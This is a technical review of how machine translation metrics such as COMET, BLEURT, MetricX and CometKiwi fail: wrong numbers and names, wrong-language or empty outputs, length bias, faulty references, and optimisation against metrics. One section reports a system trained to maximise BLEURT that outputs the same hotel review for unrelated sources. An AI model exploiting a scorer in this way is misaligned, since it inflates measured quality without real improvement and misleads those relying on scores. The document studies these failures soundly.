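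| Candidate | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Tuesday) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.913 |
| 2 (Thursday) | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.893 |
| 3 (Thursday) | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.887 |

Candidate 1 wins because its wording is closest to the other two. If the metric subtracted 0.10 whenever the weekdays differed, candidate 1 would lose 0.10 twice and fall to 0.847. The others would lose it only once, and candidate 2 would win with 0.860. A penalty of 0.05 would be too small to change the winner.

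So if the winners keep containing errors that most of the other candidates don't have, the metric probably penalises those errors too little.

### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tried this on German–English and English–German. They trained a translation model for each direction and drew 100 random translations of every sentence in WMT's 2021 test sets, about 1,000 sentences per direction. They used these translations both as candidates and as stand-in references, and chose among the candidates with each of four metrics: BLEU, chrF++ (which counts shared words and character sequences), a 2020 COMET model trained on DA grades, and a 2021 COMET model trained on MQM scores.

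In the translations that COMET scored highest, they found wrong numbers and names that most of the samples had right. One translation changed the year 1970 to 1980, and another misspelled the name of Algeria's President Tebboune as "Tebboene". To see how common such errors were, they used a program to compare the numbers in each output with those in the source, and people's names with those in a reference translation. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of expected items that appear in the output with the share of items in the output that are correct. A perfect match scores 100.

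| Output | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second human translation | 94.83 | 95.66 | 73.73 | 77.66 |
| Beam search | 95.91 | 95.73 | 71.55 | 70.03 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.22 | 93.43 | 67.59 | 62.44 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.88 | 91.37 | 65.14 | 62.50 |
| MBR with COMET (DA) | 90.34 | 89.14 | 65.33 | 54.17 |
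| MBR with COMET (MQM) | 82.35 | 77.10 | 58.15 | 53.31 |

Even the human translation scores below 100, because the program counts "15:00" for "3 pm" as a mismatch. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore checked the number mismatches by hand. About 3% of numbers were false alarms, whichever metric was used to choose the translation. Real errors made up 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the DA-trained COMET and 16.6% with the MQM-trained one.

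Surprisingly, the MQM-trained model did worse, even though MQM experts look for exactly this kind of error. Its low scores came largely from the stand-in references. When Amrhein and Sennrich instead picked the sample closest to the two human translations, its scores on numbers rose to 91.35 and 86.01, while the DA-trained model's scores hardly changed (90.83 and 88.79). Both COMET models then roughly matched BLEU on German–English numbers but were still clearly behind it on English–German ones.

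Next they measured the penalties directly by altering a human translation and recording how far the DA-trained model's average score fell. They changed a digit in a number, a letter in a name or a letter in an ordinary noun, or replaced the whole number, name or noun with another. They also ran the test on beam-search outputs with the two human translations as references, which is closer to how people normally use COMET.

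| Setting | Numbers | Names | Nouns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original COMET, against 100 samples | −0.037 | −0.068 | −0.232 |
| Original COMET, against two human translations | −0.068 | −0.123 | −0.360 |
| Retrained COMET, against 100 samples | −0.393 | −0.343 | −0.337 |

COMET penalised wrong numbers only about a sixth as much as damaged nouns. Part of this gap could reflect spelling, because a misspelt noun is no longer a word, while a changed digit still makes a valid number. But swapping whole items gave a similar result. For English–German, substituting another noun lowered the score by 0.347, while substituting another number lowered it by 0.040. The scores of two correct human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so an ordinary difference in wording can easily outweigh a wrong number.

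The third row of the table shows an attempt to fix this. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on about 640,000 graded translations plus 61,000 copies with planted errors in numbers and names. They graded each copy by subtracting a fixed 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 from the original's standardised grade. When they subtracted 0.8, the metric's average penalty for a wrong number grew about tenfold and exceeded its penalty for a wrong noun, although it still penalised replacing a single digit less than replacing a letter in a noun. The metric's agreement with people on whole systems stayed about the same.

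Retraining helped less in MBR decoding. The number scores rose to 92.65 for German–English and 90.17 for English–German, and the name scores rose to 66.48 and 60.48. For German–English, the retrained model beat one of the two overlap metrics on numbers and one on names, but for English–German it beat neither metric on either score. Adding more synthetic data didn't help.

Amrhein and Sennrich suspect the underlying language model represents different numbers almost identically. The tenfold increase suggests this isn't the whole explanation, because COMET could use much of the difference between numbers once its training grades depended on it. The original grades evidently did little to train COMET to do this, but the experiment can't show whether number errors were rare or graders didn't penalize them.

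### ACES and the pull of the reference

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is much broader, with 36,476 examples of 68 error types in 146 language pairs. Each example has a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. The good translation may have faults, but it must be better than the incorrect one. The paper scores each metric with a Kendall correlation τ, again counting ties as wrong. A metric gets −1 if it always scores the incorrect translation at least as high as the good one, and 0 if it chooses correctly half the time. The table compares two learned metrics with chrF, which counts shared character sequences, and with the average of all 24 metrics tested.

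| Error type | COMET-22 | CometKiwi | chrF | Average of 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong language | −0.318 | −0.359 | 0.691 | 0.075 |
| Undertranslation (too general a word) | 0.538 | 0.574 | −0.592 | 0.167 |
| Real-world knowledge | 0.574 | 0.582 | −0.294 | 0.282 |
| Addition | 0.333 | 0.361 | 0.642 | 0.290 |
| Overtranslation (too specific a word) | 0.690 | 0.738 | −0.696 | 0.312 |
| Mistranslation | 0.546 | 0.601 | 0.134 | 0.363 |
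| Untranslated text | 0.536 | 0.230 | 0.781 | 0.404 |
| Punctuation | 0.539 | 0.490 | 0.743 | 0.578 |
| Omission | 0.806 | 0.830 | 0.784 | 0.713 |

The averages for undertranslation and real-world knowledge are low largely because BLEU, chrF and similar metrics did poorly on them. COMET-22 and CometKiwi had more trouble with output in the wrong language and with additions. COMET-22 detected about 90% of the translations with missing content, but only 67% of those with added content.

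On the group of mistranslations that includes wrong dates, numbers, names and units, COMET's score rose from 0.016 for the 2020 model to 0.461 for COMET-22, or from about 51% correct choices to 73%. The best MetricX model of 2022 reached 0.713. xCOMET's low miss rate for swapped numbers in 2023 fits this trend, though that test didn't compare a translation containing a wrong number with a correct translation in different words. COMET got worse on wrong-language outputs, falling from 0.033 to −0.318 over the same two years.

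ACES also tested cases where the bad translation looks more like the reference than the good one does. In one example, the reference lists Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna as influences on an album. The bad translation repeats the reference word for word, except that "Garza" replaces "Madonna". The good translation has all three names right but a different sentence structure. Candidate A in the hospital letter is a similar case. As the overlap between the bad translation and the reference grew, reference-based metrics lost accuracy much faster than reference-free ones. In another set, the bad translations kept most of the reference's words but rearranged them in a way that changed the meaning. Reference-based metrics averaged a τ of 0.05 on that set, compared with 0.23 for reference-free ones.

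A metric that fails here may well lower the score for the wrong name but raise it more for the matching words. ACES records only which translation scored higher, so it can't show whether a metric ignored the error, penalised it too little or rewarded it.

The source often contained enough information to identify the correct translation. In one set of examples, the source specifies a male or female baker, the English reference has only "the baker", and the metric scores two translations, "the male baker" and "the female baker". COMET-22 scored the correct one higher at least 97% of the time when the source specified a woman. When the source specified a man in a job that people associate with women, COMET-22 was right only 19% of the time, while CometKiwi, which uses no reference, was right 90% of the time. COMET-22 also receives the source, but Amrhein and colleagues conclude that metrics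 of this kind give it too little weight.

### Outputs in the wrong language, and no output at all

COMET has no input that specifies the target language, and its encoder gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different languages. This similarity is useful for comparing a source with its translation, but it also makes a good translation into the wrong language look much like a good translation into the right one.

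*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, by Zouhar and colleagues, tested how COMET-22 scores translations in the wrong language. One online system's English–Ukrainian translations scored 0.832 on average. Replacing them with the same system's Russian translations lowered the average only to 0.807. Chinese translations scored 0.540, still higher than unrelated sentences in correct Ukrainian (0.472). For English–Russian, the system's Russian translations scored 0.853 and its Ukrainian ones 0.797. COMET-22 penalised the wrong language on average, but far too little for a translation that may be useless to its reader.

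COMET-22 did worse on ACES, where it scored the wrong-language text higher about two times in three. However, that text was a human translation into a related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish, while the text in the right language was a machine translation. COMET may have scored the human translation higher for its quality. *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023) tested ways to make neural metrics more robust and found that chrF still did better on wrong-language and punctuation errors, probably because such errors are rare in the training data and were not among the planted errors.

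Many reference-free metrics also had trouble with translations that just copied the source text. The source and its copy have identical vectors, so some metrics almost always scored the copy above a real translation. CometKiwi was an exception when the whole sentence was copied.

Zouhar and colleagues also scored files of empty lines, unrelated sentences and unrelated sentences with their words shuffled:

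| Output | COMET-22, English–German | COMET-22, German–English | CometKiwi, English–German | CometKiwi, German–English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real system | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.800 | 0.794 |
| Empty line | 0.335 | 0.353 | 0.315 | 0.537 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| Unrelated sentence, shuffled | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.232 | 0.307 |

A human grader using direct assessment (DA) would give an empty line 0. The metrics penalised empty lines heavily on average, so one missing line among good ones would lower a system's average. But in 8 of 550 German–English cases, CometKiwi scored the empty line higher than the real translation of the same source. COMET-22 did so once. Empty lines also got different scores depending on the source, so the models must have learned to associate some sources with better translations than others. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting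 the score to 0 by rule for empty outputs and for outputs in the wrong language.

### One hotel review for every source

The oddest result came from training a translation system to please a metric. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used minimum risk training, which adjusts a translation model's parameters θ to lower

R(θ) = Σ Σ P(ŷ | x; θ) · Δ(ŷ, y)

The first sum runs over pairs of a source x and its reference y, and the second over candidates ŷ, here twelve per source. P is the probability the model assigns to a candidate, and Δ is a loss that falls as the metric's score rises. Training therefore shifts probability towards candidates that score well. MBR decoding can only pick from what an existing system produces, but this training changes the system, so it can produce outputs that no ordinary system would generate.

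Yan and colleagues trained systems this way for six language directions with several metrics, including BLEURT, a learned metric from Google that compares the candidate with the reference without using the source. For English–German, BLEURT's score rose by 15% during training while BLEU fell to zero and COMET's score turned negative. The system output the same clumsy German hotel review, praising the location and the helpful staff, for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, whatever their subject. For another 386, it output the same review with one letter capitalised.

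BLEURT gave this review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was a wish for sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such a string a universal translation. Over the test set, BLEURT scored the ruined system higher than the working system it was trained from.

BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to a text, had the same weakness. A German–English system trained to score well on it produced long rows of "Mallorca!". Yan and colleagues attribute the hotel review partly to the translation data, which contained many similar reviews and so made such sentences easy to generate. They also suspect that BLEURT's training data, much of it synthetic, led it to score such sentences too highly, but they did not retrain BLEURT to check.

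Systems trained on COMET did not collapse. For English–German, COMET's score rose by 13% and BLEURT's rose slightly, while BLEU fell by 15%. Zouhar and colleagues later wrote that COMET gives high scores to universal translations, but in the experiment they cite, Yan and colleagues found them for BLEURT and BARTScore, not COMET. That experiment doesn't prove COMET safe, because Yan and colleagues detected failures by comparing metrics and would have missed a weakness that all the metrics shared.

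Two changes prevented the collapse. One was to add the usual training objective, which rewards the system for reproducing the reference word by word. The other was to train on BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET, and both pairs eliminated the repeated sentences. A bad translation that scores well on one metric is less likely to score well on two, at least if their weaknesses differ.

### The same translation with a different score

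Some of the problems in *Pitfalls* involve no translation error. One concerns translationese, wording that carries over habits of the source language. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced the English–German references from 2020 with heavily paraphrased ones, the best machine system's COMET score fell from 0.578 to 0.371, though its translations hadn't changed. The ranking of the systems stayed almost the same (Kendall's correlation 0.98).

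They also had GPT-4o paraphrase the outputs of ten systems from 2019. COMET-22 kept 91% of system pairs in the same order, and CometKiwi kept 82%. The changes in order may not be errors, because nobody checked whether the paraphrases were as good as the originals.

Scores also depend on the kind of text and the language pair. The experiment with year labels showed that COMET can learn to give higher scores based on a label alone. Zouhar and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by making a text look as if it came from a higher-scoring domain. Average DA grades in WMT's data range from 0.51 for German–Czech to 0.91 for Hindi–Bengali, so a COMET score of 0.80 can mean different things for different language pairs.

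COMET scores also depend on the software used to compute them. Under an old version of the COMET package, the same model gave the same English–German translations 0.796 instead of 0.837, and English–Chinese ones 0.911 instead of 0.862. Reducing the numerical precision from 32 to 16 bits made no meaningful difference and cut the running time on a graphics card, in one case from 113 seconds to 55. With 8-bit numbers, the average English–German score rose from 0.822 to 0.852, but the share of system pairs that COMET ranked in the same order as people did fell from 88.5% to 38.5%, below the 50% expected by chance.

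Readers often can't check for these problems. Zouhar and colleagues examined 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that at least 50 reported COMET scores without specifying the model. They released a small tool, sacreCOMET, that records the model, software version and precision used to compute a score.

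## What is lost when the metric sees no reference, 2021 to 2026

Some of the bad translations in ACES scored well because they repeated the wording of the reference. A reference-free metric avoids this trap.

A reference-free metric can also be used where no reference exists. When a hospital runs a letter through a translation system, it has no existing English version to compare the output with. The metric can score each translated letter and flag the doubtful ones for a translator. Developers also use such metrics to filter training data and to choose among candidate translations. References cost money, and they are hard to get for new subjects and for languages with few translators. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) cites an early sign that metrics could work without them. In 2021, Sweta Agrawal and colleagues matched BLEU's agreement with people by using a large multilingual translation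 model given only the source.

Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, argue on principle that the source is the evidence that counts, because a translation is adequate if it preserves the source's meaning. In their example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", it is unclear whose proposal was rejected. A translator may have to pick one reading, or may choose to, and a metric that compares candidates with that translation can then penalize the other reading, even though the source allows both equally. They want reference-free scoring to become the main way of judging adequacy, with references as supporting evidence.

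### Telling good translations apart

A metric used to choose among candidates has to rank translations of the same source. The usual segment-level correlation doesn't test this directly, because it pools the translations of all sources. A metric can get a high correlation by giving low scores to all translations of a difficult source, even if it ranks those translations badly against each other.

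Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, used MQM grades from WMT to separate the two abilities. They first computed the correlation over the whole pool, then computed it for each source across the systems' outputs and averaged the results. Finally, they kept only the sources that every system translated without major errors. They matched the sample sizes to make the three figures comparable. The table shows the English–German results for 2023 as Spearman correlations, which use only the order of the scores. GEMBA-MQM is a prompt that asks GPT-4 to mark errors in the MQM style without a reference.

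| Metric | Uses a reference | All translations pooled | Same source | Same source, all good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMET | yes | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| CometKiwi | no | 0.561 | 0.411 | 0.182 |
| xCOMET-XXL | yes | 0.716 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | no | 0.504 | 0.456 | 0.327 |
| MetricX-23 | yes | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.301 |
| MetricX-23-QE | no | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.292 |
| GEMBA-MQM | no | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |

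The reference made surprisingly little difference. MetricX-23 did about equally well with and without one, and the metric that did best on good translations didn't use one. All the metrics, with or without a reference, did worse when they had to choose among good translations.

Part of the fall would happen even if the metrics made no bigger mistakes on good translations than on bad ones. Suppose that the human grade and the metric's score both equal the translation's true quality plus some random error. If true quality has variance V, and the two errors are independent with variance σ² each, the (Pearson) correlation between grade and score is

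r = V / (V + σ²)

With V = 4 and σ² = 1, r is 0.8. If all the candidates are good and V shrinks to 0.25, r drops to 0.2, although the errors are as large as before. Translations without a major error differ only by a few minor errors, and many tie. The low figures therefore reflect both the metrics' weakness and the noise in the human grades.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that another cause is how most metrics are trained: they learn to predict the grade of one translation at a time and never have to compare two translations of the same source. They also point out that the MQM annotators graded translations individually and might have given different grades if they had compared several at once. If annotators missed small differences because they saw one candidate at a time, a metric that detected those differences would not score higher for it.

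A second test checked whether metrics give near-perfect scores to translations with no errors. Annotators had found no errors in 19% to 63% of the translations, depending on the dataset. Agrawal and colleagues set the threshold at 0.99, after rescaling each metric's scores to run from 0 to 1. On the 2023 data, nine of fifteen metrics, including COMET and others trained on DA, did not score the error-free translations that high. This may be mostly a matter of scale, because a regressor trained on DA predicts an average grade, and average grades rarely reach the maximum. GEMBA-MQM had the best balance of hits and false alarms, but it often marked no errors in GPT-4's own translations where people had marked some. A hospital that used it to decide which GPT-4 translations of letters can go out unchecked would therefore risk sending some with errors.

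### The penalty for length

The clearest sign that metrics lose something without a reference is how they score texts of different lengths. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested reference-free metrics on professionally post-edited translations between English and ten other languages. They took the first five segments of each document and built five passages, the first with one segment, the second with two, and so on. Since they regarded the translations as error-free, adding text should not have lowered the score.

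All six metrics in this test gave the five-segment passages lower scores than the single segments, in every language. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average drop ranged from 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX-24's reference-free version and from 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi, depending on the language. The other four metrics were general language models that mark errors in the MQM style. The worst of them, built on Qwen3-8B, dropped by 5.4 to 13.5 points. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale and a major one by 20, so adding four segments lowered MetricX's scores by as much as one or two minor errors would.

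The result depends on the translations being nearly perfect. Kim and colleagues use post-edits from the same collection and describe them as high-quality but not error-free. MQM adds up penalties, so if one in four of the added segments contained a minor error, a passage would deserve to lose 4 points over the four segments. Zhang and colleagues accept that longer passages could contain a few more imperfections, but consider the drops far too large to be explained that way. Their argument is persuasive for a drop of 13.5 points, but less so for CometKiwi's smallest drops.

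This kind of penalty matters when someone compares scores for different texts, for instance to remove bad examples from a training set, but it largely cancels out when all the candidates translate the same source. So Zhang and colleagues also tested whether metrics favour the shorter of two equally good translations of the same text.

They had a language model rephrase each translation five times and kept the two versions that MetricX, used with a reference, scored highest. They discarded pairs whose scores were nearly identical or more than one MQM point apart. Two professional annotators then saw the source with both versions, without length labels, and a pair stayed in the test only if both annotators judged the versions equal. Of 1,851 pairs, 1,759 passed. A metric without a length bias should choose the shorter version about half the time.

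| Metric | Shorter version preferred, from English | Shorter version preferred, into English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MetricX-24, reference-free | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL, reference-free | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, marking errors | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, marking errors | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, marking errors | 40.6% | 42.2% |

With roughly 900 pairs in each direction, chance could easily shift a figure by two or three points. The results that stand out are MetricX from English, CometKiwi into English, and Gemini's preference for longer versions. CometKiwi's bias varied by language, from none for Arabic into English (50.0%) to a strong one for Japanese into English (75.7%), although there were only 70 Japanese pairs. A bias of this size won't often override a serious error, but it could decide between two good candidates when little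 else separates them.

Zhang and colleagues traced the first effect, the penalty for longer passages, to MetricX's training data, where long texts without errors are rare because every extra sentence is another chance to make a mistake. A model trained to predict the average grade therefore learns to score long texts lower, even when it detects no errors. Larger models didn't help. In the test with rephrased pairs, the preference for shorter translations from English rose from 51.6% for the smallest version of MetricX-24 to 54.7% for the largest.

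The proposed correction changes what the model learns to predict. Instead of the total error score θ, it learns the error density:

density = θ / l

where l is the length of the segment. An error score of 6 in a text of 300 tokens and one of 12 in a text of 600 both give a density of 0.02, so a longer text no longer implies a higher target. When the model scores a new translation, it predicts the density and multiplies it by l to get back to the usual scale. The retrained MetricX produced a distribution of scores much closer to the human one, and the penalty became smaller for passages of more than three segments. On WMT's standard tests it stayed within 1.5 points of the original model. Zhang and colleagues checked the correction on the growing passages; whether it also removes the preference for the shorter of two equal translations is a separate question.

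Giving MetricX a reference also reduced the penalty for longer passages, though not to zero. Zhang and colleagues think the reference indicates how long a good translation should be. A reference-free metric could estimate that length from the source, but it evidently didn't do this well enough in their tests.

### Fluency and the source

Without a reference, a metric could also score a candidate by how well it reads. Such a metric would score candidate A in the hospital letter above candidate B. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Hanna Behnke, Marina Fomicheva and Lucia Specia found that reference-free models trained on standard datasets rely heavily on the candidate's fluency at the expense of its fidelity to the source.

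By contrast, Behzad Shayegh and colleagues report in *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (Haddow, Kocmi and colleagues, 2025) that current metrics' scores follow adequacy more closely than fluency. They also found that WMT's way of testing metrics favours those that lean towards adequacy, partly because of the translation systems included in the test data. The first finding makes it unlikely that today's metrics measure only style. But a metric can track adequacy on average and still miss a wrong weekday, and a finding about popular metrics as a group may not hold for every reference-free metric.

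Gain and colleagues measured how much metrics use the source, but they tested metrics that also take a reference. They scored 6,902 good translations from ACES, in 14 language directions, once with the original source and reference, once with only the source replaced by an unrelated one, and once with only the reference replaced. If a metric measured adequacy against the source, its score should change most when the source is wrong, because the candidate no longer translates it.

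| Metric | Everything matching | Wrong source | Wrong reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMET (higher is better) | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 |
| xCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL (lower is better) | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 |

A wrong reference lowered COMET's score more than ten times as much as a wrong source did, and it had the larger effect for 99.5% of the translations. COMET barely lowered its score for translations unrelated to their source, as long as they matched the reference. xCOMET used the source much more, but a wrong reference still had the larger effect for 96% of the translations. Gain and colleagues suggest that xCOMET uses the source more because it was trained to mark errors. It might also be because xCOMET, unlike the original COMET, encodes the texts together.

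For translation into English, giving MetricX the wrong reference did 1.68 times as much damage as giving it the wrong source, while for translation out of English the damage was about the same. MetricX may rely more on whichever text is in English, but every direction in the test included English, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a text's language from the effect of its role as source or reference.

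Relying on the reference is sensible in training, where nearly every reference is a translation of its source and comparing two texts in the same language is easier than comparing across languages. Unrelated references are also an extreme test, since a real reference with a mistake is still mostly right. The experiment therefore shows whether the source or the reference carries more weight when they conflict completely, but it gives little evidence of how often this causes wrong scores in practice.

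It also doesn't establish that reference-free metrics use the source well. They could instead rely on fluency or on what usually counts as a plausible translation. Gain and colleagues acknowledge this for language models, citing 2024 experiments by Xu Huang and colleagues in which even strong models overlooked information in the source when looking for conspicuous errors. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged translations with a reference, adding the source lowered its accuracy at ranking systems from 0.891 to 0.876. Poor use of the source is a problem for both kinds of metric, but a reference-free metric has no other text to compare the translation with.

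### Faulty references

The loss would matter less if the references were bad. Kim and colleagues checked the references' quality using WMT's MQM campaigns, in which annotators had graded the human references along with the machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, a reference came first in five of the six language pairs with graded references. In 2024, no reference came first; the Japanese–Chinese reference ranked second of 15, the English–Spanish reference eighth of 15, and the two English–German references sixth and ninth of 19.

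Over the three years, annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair. In 2024 the range was 19% to 48%. Kim and colleagues caution that the spread reflects how strictly people annotated as well as how good the references were.

In 2024, the best system beat the reference by only 0.43 MQM points per segment for English–Spanish, 0.27 for English–German and 0.13 for Japanese–Chinese, each less than the penalty for one minor error. That year's ESA grading also put the references in the top cluster for most language pairs. Good systems had caught up with the references and sometimes passed them, so it is unreasonable to treat every difference from the reference as a fault. But a reference with a few flaws can still help a metric detect a serious mistake.

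To see how metrics react to flawed references, Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, also called REBEAL, from 705 English segments and their post-edited translations into German, Chinese and Korean. They damaged the references in seven ways and scored the same candidate with the clean reference r and the damaged one r̃. Their main measure is the violation rate:

ν = share of segments where M(h, r) < M(h, r̃)

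where M is the metric and h the candidate. In other words, ν counts how often the damaged reference produces the higher score.

| Damage to the reference | chrF | xCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor noise: scrambled or missing characters | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Source copy: parts left in the source language | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong language: a translation into a third language | 0% | 12% | 14% |
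| Unaligned sentence: a neighbouring segment instead | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Content addition: a neighbouring segment attached | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Polarity flip: a negation added or removed | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| Entity swap: names replaced by others of the same type | 98% | 27% | 23% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects swapped names, but their figures support this for chrF and not for the two strongest learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX. Swapping names in the reference raised the xCOMET score in only 27% of segments and the MetricX score in only 23%, and both scores fell on average. The reaction was weak, though, with xCOMET's score falling by an average of 0.060 for swapped names, compared with 0.463 for an unaligned sentence. Scores also rose more often at the lightest level of damage, in 38% of segments for xCOMET and 30% for MetricX. That level is the most realistic, because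 87% of the real reference segments with a marked name error had only one.

The swapped-name references may differ from the clean ones in more than their names. In the paper's German example, the clean reference means roughly "When it is charged, I have a runtime of about 4 hours". The swapped-name version is built differently and contains the surname "Weber", although the source contains no name. With the swapped-name references, chrF rose by an average of 43 points out of 100. Replacing a name in a reference shouldn't make it that much more similar to a candidate. The rise was also largest where the fewest names had changed, which would make sense if the new sentences happened to be close to the candidates and each swapped name reduced the match. If so, part of the 27% and 23% reflects similar wording rather than a failure to notice names.

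The measure is also debatable. The candidate stays the same throughout, so a metric that judged it by the source would give it the same score with either reference. REBEAL treats a lower score as a sign that the metric detected the damage to the reference, but the unchanged candidate loses points for it. Gain and colleagues' test treats the same kind of drop as relying too much on the reference. If the hospital letter's reference wrongly said "Tuesday", a reference-based metric would pass Kim and colleagues' test by marking down candidate B for its correct "Thursday".

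Reference-free metrics are unaffected by this kind of damage because they don't use references. That is an advantage when references are wrong, but it doesn't show that these metrics detect wrong names in candidate translations, and REBEAL doesn't test that.

A smaller experiment with real errors is more reassuring about references. WMT had two human translations for English–German in 2024. Kim and colleagues treated one as the candidate and the other as the reference, and kept the 288 segments where annotators had found no error in the candidate. The reference was also free of errors in 73 of these and had at least one in the other 215. xCOMET's average score was 0.961 with the clean references and 0.910 with the flawed ones. But the average for CometKiwi, which uses no references, also fell between the same two groups, from 0.963 to 0.895. The segments with flawed references were apparently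 harder to translate or score, and the flaws themselves had no further visible effect on xCOMET.

Combining the two kinds of score helped only a little. On the lightest name swaps, taking the lower of xCOMET's score and that of its reference-free partner cut the violation rate from 38% to 21%, but in most segments this meant using the reference-free score and discarding the reference. The gap between the two scores detected swapped names no better than chance. It did detect references that were copied from the source or belonged to another segment, so Kim and colleagues recommend reporting both scores.

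### References in the WMT evaluation tasks

WMT's campaigns test metrics on ordinary translations, where references have their usual, mostly minor, faults. The subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) ends with "References Still Help". Lavie and colleagues found that large language models did well at ranking whole systems, but reference-based baseline metrics beat them on single segments. The reference need not be the only reason, since these are different kinds of metric and the baselines may also have gained from training on human grades. Still, a reference should help most on single segments, because it can supply the right name or weekday for that sentence.

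For 2026, WMT made references optional for the participating metrics. The references are either post-edited machine translations or synthetic references that were generated and then selected. Czech–Ukrainian has no references, and the organisers plan to analyse it separately because they expect that some metrics won't work without them. A new task tests whether metrics can identify error-free segments, which could go out without a human check. The hospital would have to make the same decision about each letter. The human grades come from cESA, in which annotators see several candidates together. The results are due at the conference in Budapest on 28 and 29 October 2026.

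## What happens when systems are optimised for the metric, 2022 to 2026

The hospital could use a metric to check its finished letters, but developers also use metrics to build the translation system itself. Some have the system generate several candidate translations and keep the one with the best score. Developers also score training data, then discard the worst examples or label one translation as better than another. In reinforcement learning, they use the score as a reward for the system's own translations, so that training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

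In each case the metric influences the translations it may later score. A high score is then weaker evidence of quality than it would be for a system built without the metric.

### Why the score rises more than the quality

Choosing by score can improve translations. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2022) used BLEURT as the metric in MBR decoding. Human graders preferred the results to ordinary beam-search output, although their BLEU scores were lower. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) tested both MBR decoding and reranking, which keeps the candidate with the highest score. People again preferred some of the selected translations. Amrhein and Sennrich found wrong numbers and names in translations chosen with COMET that year, but these two studies show that choosing by metric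 doesn't always do harm.

The measured gain is usually larger than the real one, though. Take all the candidates for one source, and measure both the metric's score M and the true quality Q in standard deviations from the average candidate. If M and Q are jointly normal with correlation r, then

Q = rM + e

where e is the part of quality that the metric doesn't capture. It averages zero and is independent of M. Now pick the candidate with the highest M out of n. Its score will be well above average, by an amount m that depends only on n. But e still averages zero, because the choice took no account of it, so the expected quality of the winner is r × m.

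| Candidates | Rise in metric score | Rise in quality, r = 0.3 | Rise in quality, r = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

When the metric's scores correlate with quality at 0.3, choosing the highest-scoring of ten candidates raises the score by 1.54 standard deviations but quality by only 0.46. Most of the winner's lead comes from metric errors that happen to favour it. This misleads people who compare systems. Average scores of whole systems normally follow quality quite closely, so they expect a large rise in the average to mean a large improvement.

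Under these assumptions, selection still helps on average whenever r is above zero. To do real harm, a metric needs a blind spot among the candidates it scores highest. Suppose 2% of candidates are in the wrong language, their quality is 5 standard deviations below average, and the metric scores them above all others. With ten candidates per source, at least one is in the wrong language for 18.3% of sources, and it wins every time. The average quality of the winners is

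0.817 × 0.46 − 0.183 × 5 = −0.54

Picking at random would have given an average of −0.10. With 100 candidates per source, a candidate in the wrong language scores highest 87% of the time, and the average falls to about −4.2. Generating more candidates helps when the metric is merely noisy, but it makes this kind of failure worse.

### Choosing among strong candidates

How much selection can help today depends on r among candidates that are already good. Wu, Troshin and colleagues tested this in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), using translations that people had graded at WMT 2025. For each of 198 English paragraphs translated into Chinese and 200 translated into Russian, they drew eight systems' translations at random. They compared the metrics' rankings with the ESA grades. They also tested language models that picked the better of two candidates.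 Each model compared every pair twice, with the order swapped, and the candidate with the most net wins ranked first.

| Method | Chinese: Kendall correlation | Chinese: found the best of eight | Russian: Kendall correlation | Russian: found the best of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.016 | 15.2% | 0.022 | 11.0% |
| CometKiwi-23-XL | 0.016 | 15.7% | 0.049 | 16.0% |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XXL | 0.023 | 18.2% | 0.064 | 17.5% |
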